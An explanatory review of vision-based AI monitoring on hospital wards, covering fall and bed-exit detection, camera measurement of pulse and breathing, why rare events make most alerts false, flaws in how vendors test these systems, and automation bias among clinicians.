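# Vision-based AI monitoring beside clinicians: accuracy, automation bias and the division of oversight

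## What do vision-based monitoring systems do on a ward?

Vision-based monitoring systems observe patients continuously through cameras or other optical sensors and use software to interpret the output. When the software recognises a situation it is set up to detect, such as a patient climbing out of bed, it alerts staff so they can check on the patient or intervene. Hospitals use these systems chiefly to prevent falls. Some also use them to measure pulse and breathing, detect agitation, or monitor psychiatric patients at night. A few care homes have tried them too.

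Falls are common in hospitals and hard to prevent. *Watching without walls* (Harerimana and Mchunu, 2026), a review of 25 studies of remote observation, puts the usual rate at three to five falls per 1,000 patient-days. Many wards use alarms that sound when a patient leaves the bed or chair, but *Attitudes Towards Remote Monitoring for Falls Prevention* (Stephen, Pu and colleagues, 2026) cites meta-analyses and a later randomised trial in which heavy use of such alarms did not reduce hospital falls. The noise also disturbs sleep and increases agitation. Sitters, staff who each stay beside one patient, are expensive, and the evidence that they prevent falls is very weak. Hospitals in the United States also have a financial motive to prevent falls, since the federal Medicare agency stopped reimbursing them for the costs of inpatient falls.

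### From the sensor to the bedside

An eighty-year-old patient may wake at three in the morning, need the toilet and start to get up without pressing the call button. To detect this, the system first needs a usable picture of a dark room. *Continuous patient monitoring with AI* (2025) describes a unit used by LookDeep Health, a Californian company. The unit is about fifteen centimetres square, switches between colour and near-infrared according to the light, and captures one frame a second. A processor inside it analyses the frames, which reduces the delay.

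Next, a neural network that the company trained on labelled ward images draws a box around each person, bed and chair, and classifies each person as patient, staff or other. This distinction matters because a patient who gets up with a nurse's help needs no alert. The software then applies fairly simple rules to the boxes. LookDeep's software counts a patient as alone when it finds, on average, fewer than two people in the room and classifies at least one of them as a patient. It smooths the result over five seconds so that one bad frame does not change it, which adds a little delay.

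If the patient is alone, the position of her body matters most. Many systems estimate pose by locating the joints in the image and connecting them into a stick figure. Lee, Kim and colleagues studied such a system on a cancer ward in South Korea in *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Video Monitoring for Inpatient Fall Prevention* (2026). Fisheye cameras on the ceiling cover rooms of four and five beds. The software computes a skeleton for each patient, follows its angles and movement from frame to frame, and classifies the action as a fall or not a fall. LookDeep's software instead measures how much the picture changes between frames and checks whether the patient crosses the edge of a "safety zone" that a remote observer has marked on the image.

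Products differ considerably in what they treat as dangerous, which determines how early they would alert staff about our patient. *Prevention of falls in hospitalized patients* (Gervasi, Perego and colleagues, 2025) lists five triggers for Verso Vision, a system at a hospital in Bergamo, Italy: the patient moves her legs out of the bed, walks a few steps away from it, stays in the toilet longer than the nurse's time limit, leaves the room, or falls. Verso Vision would therefore send an alert while she was still sitting on the bed. The Korean system sends one when a patient lies or sits on the floor, squats, or bends at the waist, so she could stand up and start across the room before it alerted anyone.

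A threshold determines which classifications lead to an alert. The software produces a score, and somebody has to choose how high it must be before staff receive a message. Gabriel, Rehani and colleagues (2026), in *Exposure-Normalized Bed and Chair Fall Rates via Continuous AI Monitoring*, describe LookDeep's version, a risk indicator that runs from green through yellow to red and triggers an alert when it first changes from green. A lower threshold raises sensitivity, the share of real events that the system detects, but also produces more false alerts.

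In Bergamo, the alert goes to the nurses' phones. On the Korean ward, the video of the patient's room enlarges on a screen at the nurses' station, blurred but clear enough to show what is happening, and a nurse looks at it before deciding whether to go. In many American hospitals, the video is checked by a virtual sitter, a person who watches several patients from another room. The sitter speaks to the patient through a loudspeaker, calls the bedside nurse if that does not work, and sounds an alarm if the nurse cannot come. Emory Healthcare in Atlanta has automated the first step with a recorded or synthetic voice that tells the patient to stay in bed until staff arrive, according to the American Hospital Association's *Why Health Systems Are Increasingly Investing in Smart Rooms* (2026).

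Staff have very little time to reach a patient after an alert. Gabriel and colleagues, all current or former LookDeep employees, timed ten falls in which the patient had left the bed and fallen elsewhere in the room. The median time between leaving the bed and falling was 18 seconds. The sample is small and excludes patients who got up and did not fall, but it gives an idea of the scale. On a Malaysian stroke ward in the review by Harerimana and Mchunu, staff took a median of 21 seconds to respond to an alert. An alert sent only once the patient is standing will therefore often come too late, and *ViFusionTST* (2025), which proposes a rival sensor under the leg of the bed, notes that most existing bed-exit systems work this way. Systems that predict the exit do better. Two studies of Ocuvera, an American product, found a median warning of about 28 seconds before a patient left the bed unattended.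 Even an early alert helps only if someone is free to respond. Gervasi and colleagues report that five patients fell in monitored beds in Bergamo, and that in all five cases the system had sent an alert but the nurses could not get there in time.

### What the sensors can see

Ordinary colour cameras give the most detail. At Virtua Health in New Jersey, according to HFM Magazine's *Smart care spreads across Virtua Health*, a thirty-fold zoom lets staff in a remote centre see a patient's pupils and intravenous lines. That detail also makes colour video the most intrusive option, and colour cameras are of little use in the dark. Near-infrared cameras use light that people cannot see, so they can film a sleeping patient in a dark room, but without colour. Early versions of LookDeep's software detected people and furniture much less well in infrared than in colour, though later training closed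 most of the gap. Infrared frames made up about a quarter of the company's test images but about 40% of the images from actual use, so its overall scores probably slightly overstate how well the software works at night.

Depth cameras measure the distance to each point in view. They show shapes without faces, which is enough for many purposes. The night-time system in *Night-Time Monitoring System (eNightLog) for Elderly Wandering Behavior* divides the room into a bed zone, a boundary zone and a leave zone, and distinguishes lying, sitting and standing. Ocuvera also uses depth images and shows staff a silhouette. LiDAR measures distance using reflected laser light, and Emory uses it to detect movements that may come before a fall. Neither technique records skin colour, so neither can show that a patient has turned pale. Virtua's rooms combine a camera with LiDAR and thermal imaging.

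All of these sensors need a clear view of the patient, which a curtain, a thick blanket or a visitor can block. Hospitals also deliberately keep some areas out of view. The Korean ward has no cameras in its bathrooms, corridors or single rooms, and the software blurs the picture further when staff draw the curtains for a procedure. The toilet timer in Bergamo covers an area where patients fall but cameras would be inappropriate.

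A camera can also estimate pulse and breathing by a method called remote photoplethysmography. Each heartbeat sends blood into the small vessels of the skin, where it absorbs some of the light and changes the skin's colour too slightly for the eye to notice. The software averages the colour over a patch of skin, usually on the face, tracks that average over time, and counts the peaks. Skin also reflects light straight off its surface, and *Integrating Remote Photoplethysmography and Machine Learning on Multimodal Dataset* explains that this reflection carries no information about the heart. The reflection can be far stronger than the signal, so a turn of the head may hide the pulse. Breathing is easier to measure because the chest and torso visibly move. *DeepRespNet* lists tracking this movement as the main alternative to skin colour for measuring breathing rate, and depth images can also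 be used. *A Review of Patient Bed Sensors for Monitoring of Vital Signs* says that darker skin, low light and movement make camera measurement difficult, and at least two of these are common on a ward at night.

### What hospitals use them for

Fall prevention is by far the most common use, and most published studies concern it. Separate products measure vital signs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created a category for them when it reviewed software from Oxehealth, a company that grew out of Oxford University. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Oxehealth Vital Signs* defines the category as software that estimates pulse and breathing rates from video and is "not intended to independently direct therapy". The FDA (2026) cleared a further submission from the company in February. These products appeal partly because they could save time. *Seconds Matter* cites a study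 in four English hospitals in which a full manual check of vital signs took five minutes and one second per patient, excluding interruptions. A camera that measures pulse and breathing covers only part of that check, because the nurse still has to measure blood pressure, oxygen saturation and temperature.

Some newer systems look for signs of agitation and delirium, a state of acute confusion common in older and very ill patients. *Research progress in agitation early warning monitoring and new technologies* describes networks trained to recognise repeated grasping with the hands, twisting of the trunk and repeated attempts to sit up. A hospital in Suffolk, Virginia, uses a simpler version daily. Its vice president of nursing told the television station WTKR that the ceiling camera detects when patients fidget or pick at their clothes and alerts the nurse. The vice president's informal estimate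 was that nine times out of ten the patient needs the toilet.

Vision-based systems appeal to psychiatric wards because staff can check a sleeping patient's pulse and breathing without opening the door. Oxehealth has supplied one such system, Oxevision, to psychiatric wards in England. At OSF HealthCare in Illinois, sensors detect whether patients turn over in bed by themselves, so that nurses can reposition those who do not and prevent pressure sores. Some hospitals also use the software to monitor their own staff. Houston Methodist's *AI-Enabled Virtual Care Platforms* (2025) lists hand hygiene compliance among the things its cameras monitor. A system that a hospital buys for falls can also collect data about employees. LookDeep's software, for example, can work out what share of every hour a patient spent with staff in the room.

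### How widely hospitals use them in 2026

Large American health systems now appear to be fitting cameras as standard equipment, judging by their own figures. AdventHealth, based in Florida, aims to equip 13,000 rooms in 57 hospitals by the end of 2026, which the American Hospital Association calls the largest project of its kind on record. In Houston Methodist's account, a hospital chief executive says the system monitors patients in "almost every single patient room". The University of Chicago's hospitals are installing more than 1,800 devices, according to the American Hospital Association's *UChicago Medicine to Implement Smart Hospital Platform* (2026). *Ardent Expands AI Virtual Nursing in 2,000 Hospital Rooms* reports that Ardent Health is extending AI-assisted observation to 2,000 rooms.

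Several of these numbers are targets, and a room with a camera does not necessarily have a patient under watch, because the same equipment also handles video calls, remote admissions and digital whiteboards. UCHealth in Colorado, for example, has virtual monitoring tools across 15 hospitals, but its *Creating space and time for the art of nursing* (2026) reports an average of 120 patients a day under its digital sitters. Those sitters made over 169,000 interventions in the fiscal year, or roughly four per patient per day.

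Research on these systems lags behind their installation. Stephen and colleagues searched the literature in July 2025 and found automated alert systems only in small pilot evaluations. They found no studies of virtual sitters in care homes, where nurses more usually glanced at a screen between other duties.

### Three roles for the software

A hospital can use the same camera and software in quite different ways, and the risks depend more on that choice than on the sensor.

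In the most cautious arrangement, the software adds alerts and human checks stay as they were. Nurses still do their rounds, assess each patient's risk of falling and answer call bells, but they also get occasional alerts on their phones. Gervasi and colleagues present the Bergamo system this way, as an addition to risk scores, patient education and staff training. If the software misses a patient, she is no worse off than without it, provided that nurses still check on her as often as before.

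The software can also direct a virtual sitter's attention. Virtual sitting does not need AI. Of the 25 studies that Harerimana and Mchunu reviewed, 17 relied entirely on human observation for detection and seven used AI. One person usually watches between six and 15 patients, and nobody can look closely at 15 pictures for a whole shift. At Sanford Health in the Dakotas and Minnesota, the software gives a visual cue to the person watching several patients, the chief nursing officer told TechTarget (*How smart rooms are supporting virtual nursing operations*). The sitter can still notice a patient whom the software has missed, but each cue draws attention away from the other patients, so a patient who gets no cue may get less of the sitter's time than before.

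Finally, the software can replace some human checks. In six of the reviewed studies, alerts went straight to ward staff, with no observer at a screen. A hospital may also use camera readings in place of some nursing observations, which staff make in person at set intervals. A nurse manager at UCHealth hopes that the new system there will give nurses a view of the patient "without requiring them to be in the room for every check". If the software misses something, there may be nobody else looking until the next scheduled check.

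Vision-based AI monitoring differs from virtual sitting, in which a person watches patients remotely instead of at the bedside and software is optional. UCHealth's *Centralized sitter model supports patient safety* reports that the use of in-person sitters on acute wards has fallen by nearly 20% since its virtual sitter programme began in August 2025.

Alerts meant to add to nurses' checks can also come to replace them without anyone deciding to change the policy. On a busy night, for example, a nurse may skip a room because the camera is on. This can involve automation bias, the tendency to let a system's output replace one's own checking and judgement, and automation complacency, which is checking a system less carefully because it is usually right. Alarm fatigue, by contrast, is a slower or absent response to alerts after many false or unimportant ones. Stephen and colleagues warn that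 video monitoring does not remove alarm fatigue, especially where nurses have several things to do at once. Harerimana and Mchunu cite a figure of only 50.9% of alerts attended where no dedicated observer was on duty.

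## Why can an accurate detector still give mostly false alerts?

Most of a monitoring system's alerts can be false even if it detects nearly every fall and rarely alerts otherwise, because falls are rare. A ward has hundreds of thousands of uneventful patient-minutes for every fall, so even a tiny error rate in those minutes produces more false alerts than true ones.

### The three measures

Each time the software judges a stretch of video, there are four possible outcomes. A true positive (TP) is a real event that triggers an alert, and a false negative (FN) is a real event that does not. A false positive (FP) is an alert with no event behind it, and a true negative (TN) is an uneventful stretch in which the system stays silent. The main measures combine these counts:

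- Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN), the share of real events that the system detects.
- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of event-free periods in which it stays silent.
- Positive predictive value = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alerts that have a real event behind them. Engineers usually call this precision.

Positive predictive value matters most to the nurse who has to answer the alerts, and it depends on how common the event is as well as on the detector. If p is the share of judged periods that contain an event, then:

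Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

When p is very small, the false alerts in the second half of the denominator swamp the true ones.

### A worked example

An illustrative ward with 30 patients and 1.3 falls per 1,000 patient-days has 0.039 falls a day, or about one every 26 days. If the software judges each patient once a minute, it makes 43,200 judgements a day. At 99.9% specificity and 95% sensitivity, it sends about 43 false alerts and 0.037 true ones a day, so only about one alert in 1,170 is for a real fall.

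Most alerts would still be false at a higher fall rate than the low one in this example. At four falls per 1,000 patient-days, the middle of the usual range, about one alert in 380 would be true. For half of the alerts to be true at the original rate, the software would have to raise a false alert in fewer than one uneventful minute in a million.

Suppose the software looks for risky bed exits instead, and these happen ten times a day. With the same sensitivity and specificity, it would give 9.5 true alerts and the same 43 false ones each day, so about 18% of alerts would be true. The share rises because risky bed exits are about 250 times as common as falls. This is a second reason, besides the earlier warning, to alert staff to bed exits rather than falls.

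The example treats every minute as a separate trial, but real errors come in runs, because a rumpled blanket that looks like a patient sitting up will probably still look like one a minute later. Real systems therefore merge neighbouring detections into episodes. Ryu and Jung (2026), in *From zero-target transfer to target-site personalization*, say that several video windows showing the same fall should lead to one alert. Junca and Junca (2026), in *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell*, put a thermal camera and a microphone in one occupied bedroom, with a simple trigger to pick out moments worth analysing. The trigger fired 3,769 times in about 98 hours, and merging reduced these to 543 episodes. If errors on the imaginary ward came in runs of ten minutes, merging would cut the 43 false alerts to about four a day. Even then, only about one fall alert in 120 would be true.

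Real data show the same effect. In *A smartphone-based online system for fall detection with alert notifications* (2021), Harari, Shawen and colleagues gave 23 people at high risk of falling a phone that detected falls with its motion sensors. The same arithmetic applies to cameras. Over 2,070 days, the software classified 14.9 million short recordings, caught 27 of 37 falls and sent 45 false alerts. Its specificity was about 99.9997%, yet only 37.5% of the alerts were true. About four in ten of the false alerts were stumbles, which a nurse might well want to know about.

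Most detectors are far less specific than that. In *Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Using Machine Learning*, a specificity of 95.5%, which would be nearly ideal in several other fields, meant more than five false alarms an hour. Older hospital equipment also produces many false alarms. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* (Abdelbaky, Elmasry and colleagues, 2025) cites a report in which 88.8% of heart-rhythm alarms in intensive care were false.

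### How the unit of scoring changes the result

The same software gets different scores depending on whether researchers count video frames, clips, events or patient-days. If a patient lies on the floor for ten minutes and the software recognises this only after the first minute, its sensitivity is 90% by frame and 100% by event, but neither figure shows that the alert came a minute late.

Testing on clips causes a different problem, because somebody has to choose the clips. Brown Kramer, Sabalka and colleagues, most of whom work at Ocuvera, describe how this affected the company in *Automated Depth Video Monitoring For Fall Reduction*. Ocuvera had over 200,000 hours of hospital video, too much to rerun after every software change, so it tested each change on all the bed exits its staff had found, plus a random sample of the remaining video. Counted by clip, almost all of the alerts were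 true, but most of the clips showed bed exits, which are rare on a real ward. When the company weighted the random clips to represent all the video they came from, fewer than half of the alerts were true.

Scoring by event requires a definition of a non-event, and there is no obvious way to count how many times a day a patient does not fall. Broadley, Klenk and colleagues (2018), in *Methods for the Real-World Evaluation of Fall Detection Technology*, reviewed 22 studies and found no agreement on how to define a non-fall. In one study, specificity rose from between 83% and 91% to at least 98% when the definition was broadened to include movements that look less like falls. Broadley and colleagues recommend reporting sensitivity and positive predictive value instead of specificity in real-world tests.

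Positive predictive value also depends on what counts as a true alert. In Ocuvera's hospital studies, an alert counted as true if at least one nurse who reviewed the video thought the patient's behaviour warranted a check. This definition is reasonable, since such an alert is useful even if the patient then lies back down. But the resulting figure cannot be compared with one from a company that counts only actual bed exits.

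False alerts per patient-day are easier to interpret because they do not require a definition of a non-fall and they directly indicate workload. On a ward of 30 patients, one false alert per patient-day means 30 false alerts a day, or more than one an hour.

The choice of unit also affects how certain a result is. One restless patient may supply dozens of very similar bed exits. In one test, Ocuvera's software had a sensitivity of 92.9% over 4,677 bed exits. The margin of error would be about one percentage point if every exit were independent, but it was five points when the company allowed for differences between patients.

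Accuracy, the share of all judgements that are correct, is a poor measure of how well a detector finds rare events. Software that never sent an alert would be more than 99.9999% accurate on the imaginary ward, because nearly every minute is uneventful, while the working detector would be only 99.9% accurate. Broadley and colleagues describe an algorithm for wearable sensors that was 96% accurate but detected only 14% of falls.

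### How the threshold trades warning time against false alerts

Many studies report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which does not depend on any threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen clip with a fall gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clip without one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A hospital cannot use it to work out how many alerts its nurses will get. Ryu and Jung adapted three AI models to detect falls and found average AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.96 on video collections the models had not trained on. The models' detections still depended heavily on the threshold, and the models sometimes mistook a person already on the floor for a new fall.

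In a system that predicts bed exits, the threshold also determines how much warning staff get. A patient about to get up may first stir, then push back the blanket, sit up and swing her legs over the edge. With a low threshold, the system sends an alert when she stirs. This gives the nurse the most time, but patients often stir and go back to sleep, and each time can cause a false alert. If the threshold is high, the alert comes only when her feet are nearly on the floor, so there are few false alerts but little time to respond. Getting both more warning and fewer false alerts requires a better detector.

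Someone therefore has to decide how many false alerts an extra detection is worth. Ocuvera's developers used to accept a change to the software only if it improved both sensitivity and positive predictive value, and had long debates whenever one rose and the other fell. They now combine sensitivity and the number of alerts per day into a single score that gives sensitivity much more weight. This speeds up development but builds the company's judgement about the trade-off into the product. Hospitals can adjust the alert threshold, and a ward with two nurses at night may well need a different setting from one with six.

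Some newer systems use a vision-language model, an AI model that takes images or video with text and answers in text. The wording of the model's instructions can have the same effect as a threshold. Junca and Junca, who founded the company that is developing the bedroom system, told such a model not to count a person who goes out of view as a fall. The model detected 69% of staged falls by two people in a laboratory with that sentence and 83% without it, and made no false detections in 182 other clips either way. In the bedroom, however, removing the sentence led the model to classify two deliberate lie-downs as falls. With identical instructions, three versions of the model detected 86%, 80% and 69% of the laboratory falls, and the newest detected the fewest. A supplier's routine update could therefore change how many falls a system misses, even if nobody at the hospital changes the settings.

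### Why tests can be easier than the ward

Real falls are hard to record, so most developers film healthy volunteers who fall on purpose. Volunteers know that the fall is coming and that the landing is safe, which Broadley and colleagues argue probably suppresses the reflexes people use to break a real fall. They cite *Evaluation of Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Algorithms on Real-World Falls* (Bagalà, Becker and colleagues, 2012), which tested 13 published methods for wearable sensors on real falls. Average sensitivity was 57% and average specificity 83%, compared with 91% and 99% in the original tests with simulated falls.

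Video models lose even more in some tests. In *OmniFall*, Schneider, Marinov and colleagues (2025) trained a model separately on each of seven collections of staged falls, then tested each version on new clips from its own collection and on videos of genuine accidents. Sensitivity dropped from 91% on the staged clips to 51% on the accident videos for the version trained on the largest collection, and from 100% to 8% for another. The accident videos include outdoor scenes and moving cameras, so the drop would probably be smaller for a fixed camera on a ward. Actors also tend to stand up straight away, so staged videos rarely show anyone lying on the floor for long. The version trained on the largest collection recognised 92% of people already on the floor in its own collection but only 10% in the accident videos.

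Laboratory tests can also understate false alerts. Junca and Junca trained a conventional detector on thermal recordings from a laboratory. It caught every fall by two people who were not in its training data and flagged only 1.1% of the other clips, but in the occupied bedroom it gave 14.2 false alarms a day. Short tests can mislead too. *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system* reports that a wearable system gave no false alarms in nearly 29 hours of recordings from five young adults, and ten in 214 hours among care-home residents, who had one real fall in that time. At the care-home rate, 29 hours would produce only one or two false alarms, so the absence of any among the young adults is weak evidence that the system worked better for them.

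A detector may also learn to recognise the room instead of the fall. If every fall in the training videos happens on a blue crash mat, for example, the software may learn to look for the mat. It will then do well on test clips from the same room and badly everywhere else. Ryu and Jung guarded against this by training on eight collections of video and testing on a ninth. Clips of the same patient can also be too alike, so Ocuvera keeps test patients separate from training patients and tries to stop its developers from seeing the test patients' video. The company acknowledges that this shows how well the system works for new patients, and that separating hospitals would better test how well it works in new buildings.

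The most misleading fault is to count only the events that the system itself flagged. Missed falls then disappear from the data, and sensitivity looks perfect no matter how many the system missed. Gabriel and colleagues took the falls in their study from LookDeep's own alarm records, and they acknowledge that any falls the software missed are absent. On a benchmark of 31 video sequences, the software missed about one fall in four and raised no false alarms. They conclude that it generates none, but it had almost no opportunity to raise one, because the benchmark was so small and every sequence came from a collection of falls.

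Finding missed events requires a record that does not depend on the software. Incident reports provide one, but staff do not report every fall and may write down the wrong time. People who watch video also miss events, and Ocuvera's random sample showed that its staff had overlooked hundreds of bed exits. A hospital that reviews only the video behind alerts will find the false alerts but not the missed events, so it also needs to check some video in which the system raised no alert.

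### Figures a hospital should ask for

A hospital can ask the manufacturer for the following figures before it buys a system, and measure them again on its own wards:

- Missed events, counted from an independent record. This should combine incident reports with a random sample of video that produced no alert, and the manufacturer should give the number of events and patients as well as the percentage.
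- False alerts per patient-day, at the threshold the ward will actually use and after the software has merged repeated detections. Raw counts matter here too. Broadley and colleagues calculate that one study's specificity of "0.99" could mean anything from 18 to 51 false alarms.
- Warning time, including the shortest warnings as well as the median. The hospital should also ask which events the figure leaves out. Ocuvera's median of 28 seconds comes from 318 bed exits by 64 patients, all of whom started out lying down and alone.
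- Time offline, including time when the camera works but cannot see the patient. None of the studies of cameras and other fixed sensors in Broadley and colleagues' review reported how long people were in view. Systems that rely on a remote AI service can also fail when the service does. During Junca and Junca's study, the time their model took to answer rose from about nine seconds to between 50 and 170, and often it did not answer at all.
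- Results by patient group, including age, mobility, cognitive impairment and, for cameras that measure pulse from skin colour, skin tone. An average can hide large differences: in the care-home test of the wearable system, two of the nine residents accounted for most of the false alarms.

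## How accurate are the cameras in real wards?

The better-tested systems recognise patients and beds well and detect most bed exits, but there is little evidence on falls. Cameras that measure pulse and breathing usually give readings close to those of contact monitors, but in intensive care they gave no reading for a large part of the time. Trials of these cameras on ordinary wards are at an earlier stage. Manufacturers ran most of the tests on movement and falls, while university hospitals did much of the work on vital signs, sometimes with a manufacturer.

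### Recognising the patient and who is with her

The main study of LookDeep's software, *Continuous patient monitoring with AI*, covers 11 hospitals in three American states, all part of one healthcare network. The company published the software's output for 387 patients at high risk of falling, over 1,466 patient-days, but the researchers checked the software against human judgement on two much smaller samples: 10,000 still images and recordings of ten patients.

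A professional team labelled the people, their roles and the furniture in the images by hand. The study reports the software's F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, is low if either is low, and has a maximum of 1. The newest version scored 0.92 across people, beds and chairs, and 0.91 for people only. A general-purpose detector without the company's training scored 0.41 for people. The newest version also scored 0.98 for recognising the patient and 0.92 for judging from an image whether the patient was alone.

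These are good scores for single frames, but the software's five-second smoothing does not help if a patient lies for an hour in a position the software fails to recognise.

The study's summary also gives a figure of 0.82 ± 0.15, which measures how well the software's output matched a human log of when patients were alone, not how accurately it detected falls. Observers watched blurred video summaries of ten patients who had fallen, covering 54 patient-days in three hospitals, and noted to within a second or two when each patient was alone. For each patient-day, the researchers used logistic regression, a statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no answer, to test how well the software's output predicted the log second by second. The predictions were right 82% of the time on average, with averages of 84% by day and 80% at night. Accuracy varied a good deal between patient-days, with a standard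 deviation of 0.15.

The figure may overstate how well the software works, because a program that always output "alone" would also score well if patients are alone most of the time. But the researchers used an older version for this test, with an F1 of 0.85 for detecting people, so the current one probably does better.

For one patient, the software overestimated the time spent alone at night, perhaps because it failed to detect another person in the dark room. This kind of error can alert a nurse when a colleague is already at the bedside. Detecting a second person who is not there is more dangerous, because the software will then treat the patient as accompanied when she gets up by herself.

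The study also estimates how long staff spend with each patient, and reports an average error of one or two minutes an hour. But nobody logged the staff visits independently. The study checked its estimates against a reference that combined a human log of when patients were alone with the software's own classification of whether a second person was staff. If the software misclassified a visitor as a nurse, the same mistake could appear in both the estimate and the reference. The result is therefore weak support for using the system to judge how much time nurses spend with their patients.

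The hospital network paid for the study as part of its business agreement with LookDeep. All the authors were current or former employees, and the company reviewed the manuscript before submission.

### Bed exits and falls

The most detailed figures for bed exits come from an older system. In 2018, Ocuvera completed two studies of its depth camera in a total of 15 hospitals, with grants from the US Department of Agriculture and a Nebraska research programme. The system first ran in silent mode, monitoring patients without showing staff its output. Brown Kramer and colleagues report that it detected 97.4% of unattended bed exits in this period. Silent mode is the right time to measure sensitivity, because nurses who respond to alerts prevent many of the exits the system predicts.

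Nurses then began to receive the alerts. One or two nurses reviewed the video behind each of 4,190 alerts and judged 59.4% to be true, under the broad definition that the patient's behaviour warranted a check. The other 1,703 were false. In later installations, more than 70% of alerts were true. Sensitivity was 98.4% in a trial at an academic medical centre with 16 prototypes and over 650 patients. It was lower, at 92.9%, in the company's test on its own video, but the margin of error for that test just includes the result from the 2018 studies.

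Fall detection is harder to test because falls are rare. Gabriel and colleagues analysed 356,391 hourly records from LookDeep's monitors in one American health system, from August 2024 to December 2025, and matched 43 confirmed falls to them. If each record represents a full hour, that is about 2.9 falls per 1,000 patient-days. This is slightly below the usual hospital range, even though staff had chosen these patients for their high risk of falling. Observation may have prevented some falls, but the count also leaves out any that the system missed, because the list of falls came from its own alarms.

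The small benchmark on which the software missed about one fall in four also tested how accurately it timed falls. The software's time for a fall differed from the reviewers' time by a median of 22 seconds, and by 83 seconds or more for the worst tenth of falls. These errors are large given that patients in the same study fell a median of 18 seconds after leaving the bed. The researchers also planned to test how accurately the software detected when patients left the bed or chair, but none of the falls had usable data for that test.

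The software was poor at identifying where the patient was, with an average F1 of 0.53 across the possible positions. Its confidence was also badly calibrated, differing from its actual accuracy by an average of 45 percentage points. In a larger collection of 91 falls recorded between 2022 and 2026, it had no position for the patient at the moment of the alarm in 23 cases.

Such errors also affect research that uses the software's output. Gabriel and colleagues estimate 17.8 falls per 1,000 hours in a chair and 4.3 per 1,000 hours in bed. The bed rate equals over 100 falls per 1,000 days, far above any normal hospital rate, because the calculation includes only the 42 eligible monitors that recorded a fall and leaves out thousands that did not. Neither rate therefore describes monitored patients in general. After adjustment for time and place, the chair rate was 2.35 times the bed rate, with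 a 95% confidence interval from 0.87 to 6.33, so chairs may not be riskier. When the researchers simulated different levels of confusion between beds and chairs, the ratio rose to between 4.49 and 13.17.

The same study tested three of Google's Gemini models, which are vision-language models, on video of real hospital events. The comparison included 38 visible falls and four clips without a fall:

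| Model | Falls detected | Clips without a fall that the model classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84% | 3 of 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68% | 4 of 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45% | 4 of 4 |

The newest of the three models missed more than half of the falls, although it was the best at timing those it detected. Four clips are far too few to estimate a false-alert rate. The missed falls tended to be slow or subtle, or to happen close to furniture. These models may therefore miss a frail patient who slides gradually off the bed.

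LookDeep carried out the 2026 analysis as part of its own operations, without an outside grant. No independent evaluator produced its accuracy figures or Ocuvera's, though Ocuvera's report had one university co-author. A hospital cannot use the figures to choose between the two products, because Ocuvera measured bed exits and LookDeep measured falls.

### Pulse and breathing

A test of a camera's vital-sign readings should report both how far they are from a contact monitor's and how often the camera gives no reading, because a manufacturer can reduce the average error by making the software discard more doubtful readings. Researchers often test the cameras in intensive care, where patients, unlike most patients on ordinary wards, already wear electrodes that measure pulse and breathing continuously.

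*Non-contact physiological monitoring of post-operative patients in the intensive care unit* describes a test of camera monitoring with 15 patients at the Churchill Hospital in Oxford. The researchers put an infrared-sensitive camera on a trolley at the foot of the bed and compared its readings with those from the bedside monitor. They recorded 233.5 hours of video, of which about 194 remained after they removed periods when someone blocked the view or the patient needed privacy. The software produced a pulse reading for 103 of those hours, or 44% of the whole recording.

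A Dutch project called ForSee, run by the Catharina Hospital in Eindhoven, Eindhoven University of Technology and Philips, tested a more elaborate set-up. *Camera-Based Continuous Heart and Respiration Rate Monitoring in the ICU* (2025) analysed nearly 700 hours of video of 35 patients, 24 recovering from planned heart surgery and 11 admitted as emergencies. The system used a colour camera when there was enough light and an infrared camera otherwise. The researchers checked pulse against an electrocardiogram (ECG), and breathing against airflow, airway pressure or electrodes on the chest. Dutch research funders, a heart charity, Philips and the hospital's own research fund paid for the work.

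The average error for pulse was 6.5 beats a minute, and 81.5% of readings were within five beats of the ECG. That share was 91% among heart surgery patients but only 62.6% among emergency patients, though the researchers caution that the groups are too small to show whether the difference was systematic. One likely reason for it is irregular heart rhythm, which affected the readings of seven emergency patients and three surgical ones. The software breaks down the colour changes in each minute of video by frequency and takes the strongest frequency as the pulse. An irregular heartbeat has no single frequency, so the result can be badly wrong. This is a serious weakness in a system for heart patients, because a disturbed rhythm is one of the complications that doctors most want to catch.

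For breathing, the average error was 1.1 breaths a minute, and 91.1% of readings were within three breaths of the reference. The software is designed for breathing that moves the whole chest up and down together, and it rejects a minute of video if it detects other movement. The 91.1% figure is partly guaranteed because the researchers set the limit for rejection so that about 90% of the remaining readings from these same patients would be within three breaths. The rejections left no reading for 35% of the usable time after heart surgery and 53% among emergency patients. With the same limit, a new group of patients might get less accurate readings, fewer readings, or both.

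Newborns are harder to measure. *Continuous non-contact vital sign monitoring of neonates in intensive care units* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Grafton and colleagues, 2024) describes a single camera that records colour and depth. The camera's average errors were 7.7 beats a minute for pulse, 4.8 breaths a minute for breathing and 3.4 percentage points for blood oxygen saturation. The oxygen error is a serious limitation, because clinicians may act on a change of only a few points.

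*Deep Learning-Enabled Sleep Staging From Vital Signs and Activity* (2023) shows how often Oxevision, the system used on psychiatric wards in England, gives a reading. The researchers ran components of the system on near-infrared video of volunteers in bed. On average, these produced a usable pulse for 90% of the time in bed and a usable breathing rate for 91%, but for some volunteers the figure was only about two-thirds. These percentages do not measure accuracy, because a reading counts as usable if it meets the software's own quality criteria. One criterion is how regular the intervals between heartbeats are, so a person with an irregular heart rhythm might get fewer readings.

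The studies differ greatly in how much time passed without a reading:

| Study | People monitored | No pulse reading | No breathing reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Non-contact physiological monitoring of post-operative patients in the intensive care unit* | 15 intensive care patients after surgery | 47% | 37% |
| *Camera-Based Continuous Heart and Respiration Rate Monitoring in the ICU* | 35 intensive care patients | 18% | 41% |
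| *Deep Learning-Enabled Sleep Staging From Vital Signs and Activity* | Volunteers in bed | 10% | 9% |

The two intensive care studies count only the time when the camera had a clear view, so patients went without readings for longer than the table shows. A volunteer asleep in bed is also much easier to measure than a patient being turned, washed and treated by staff.

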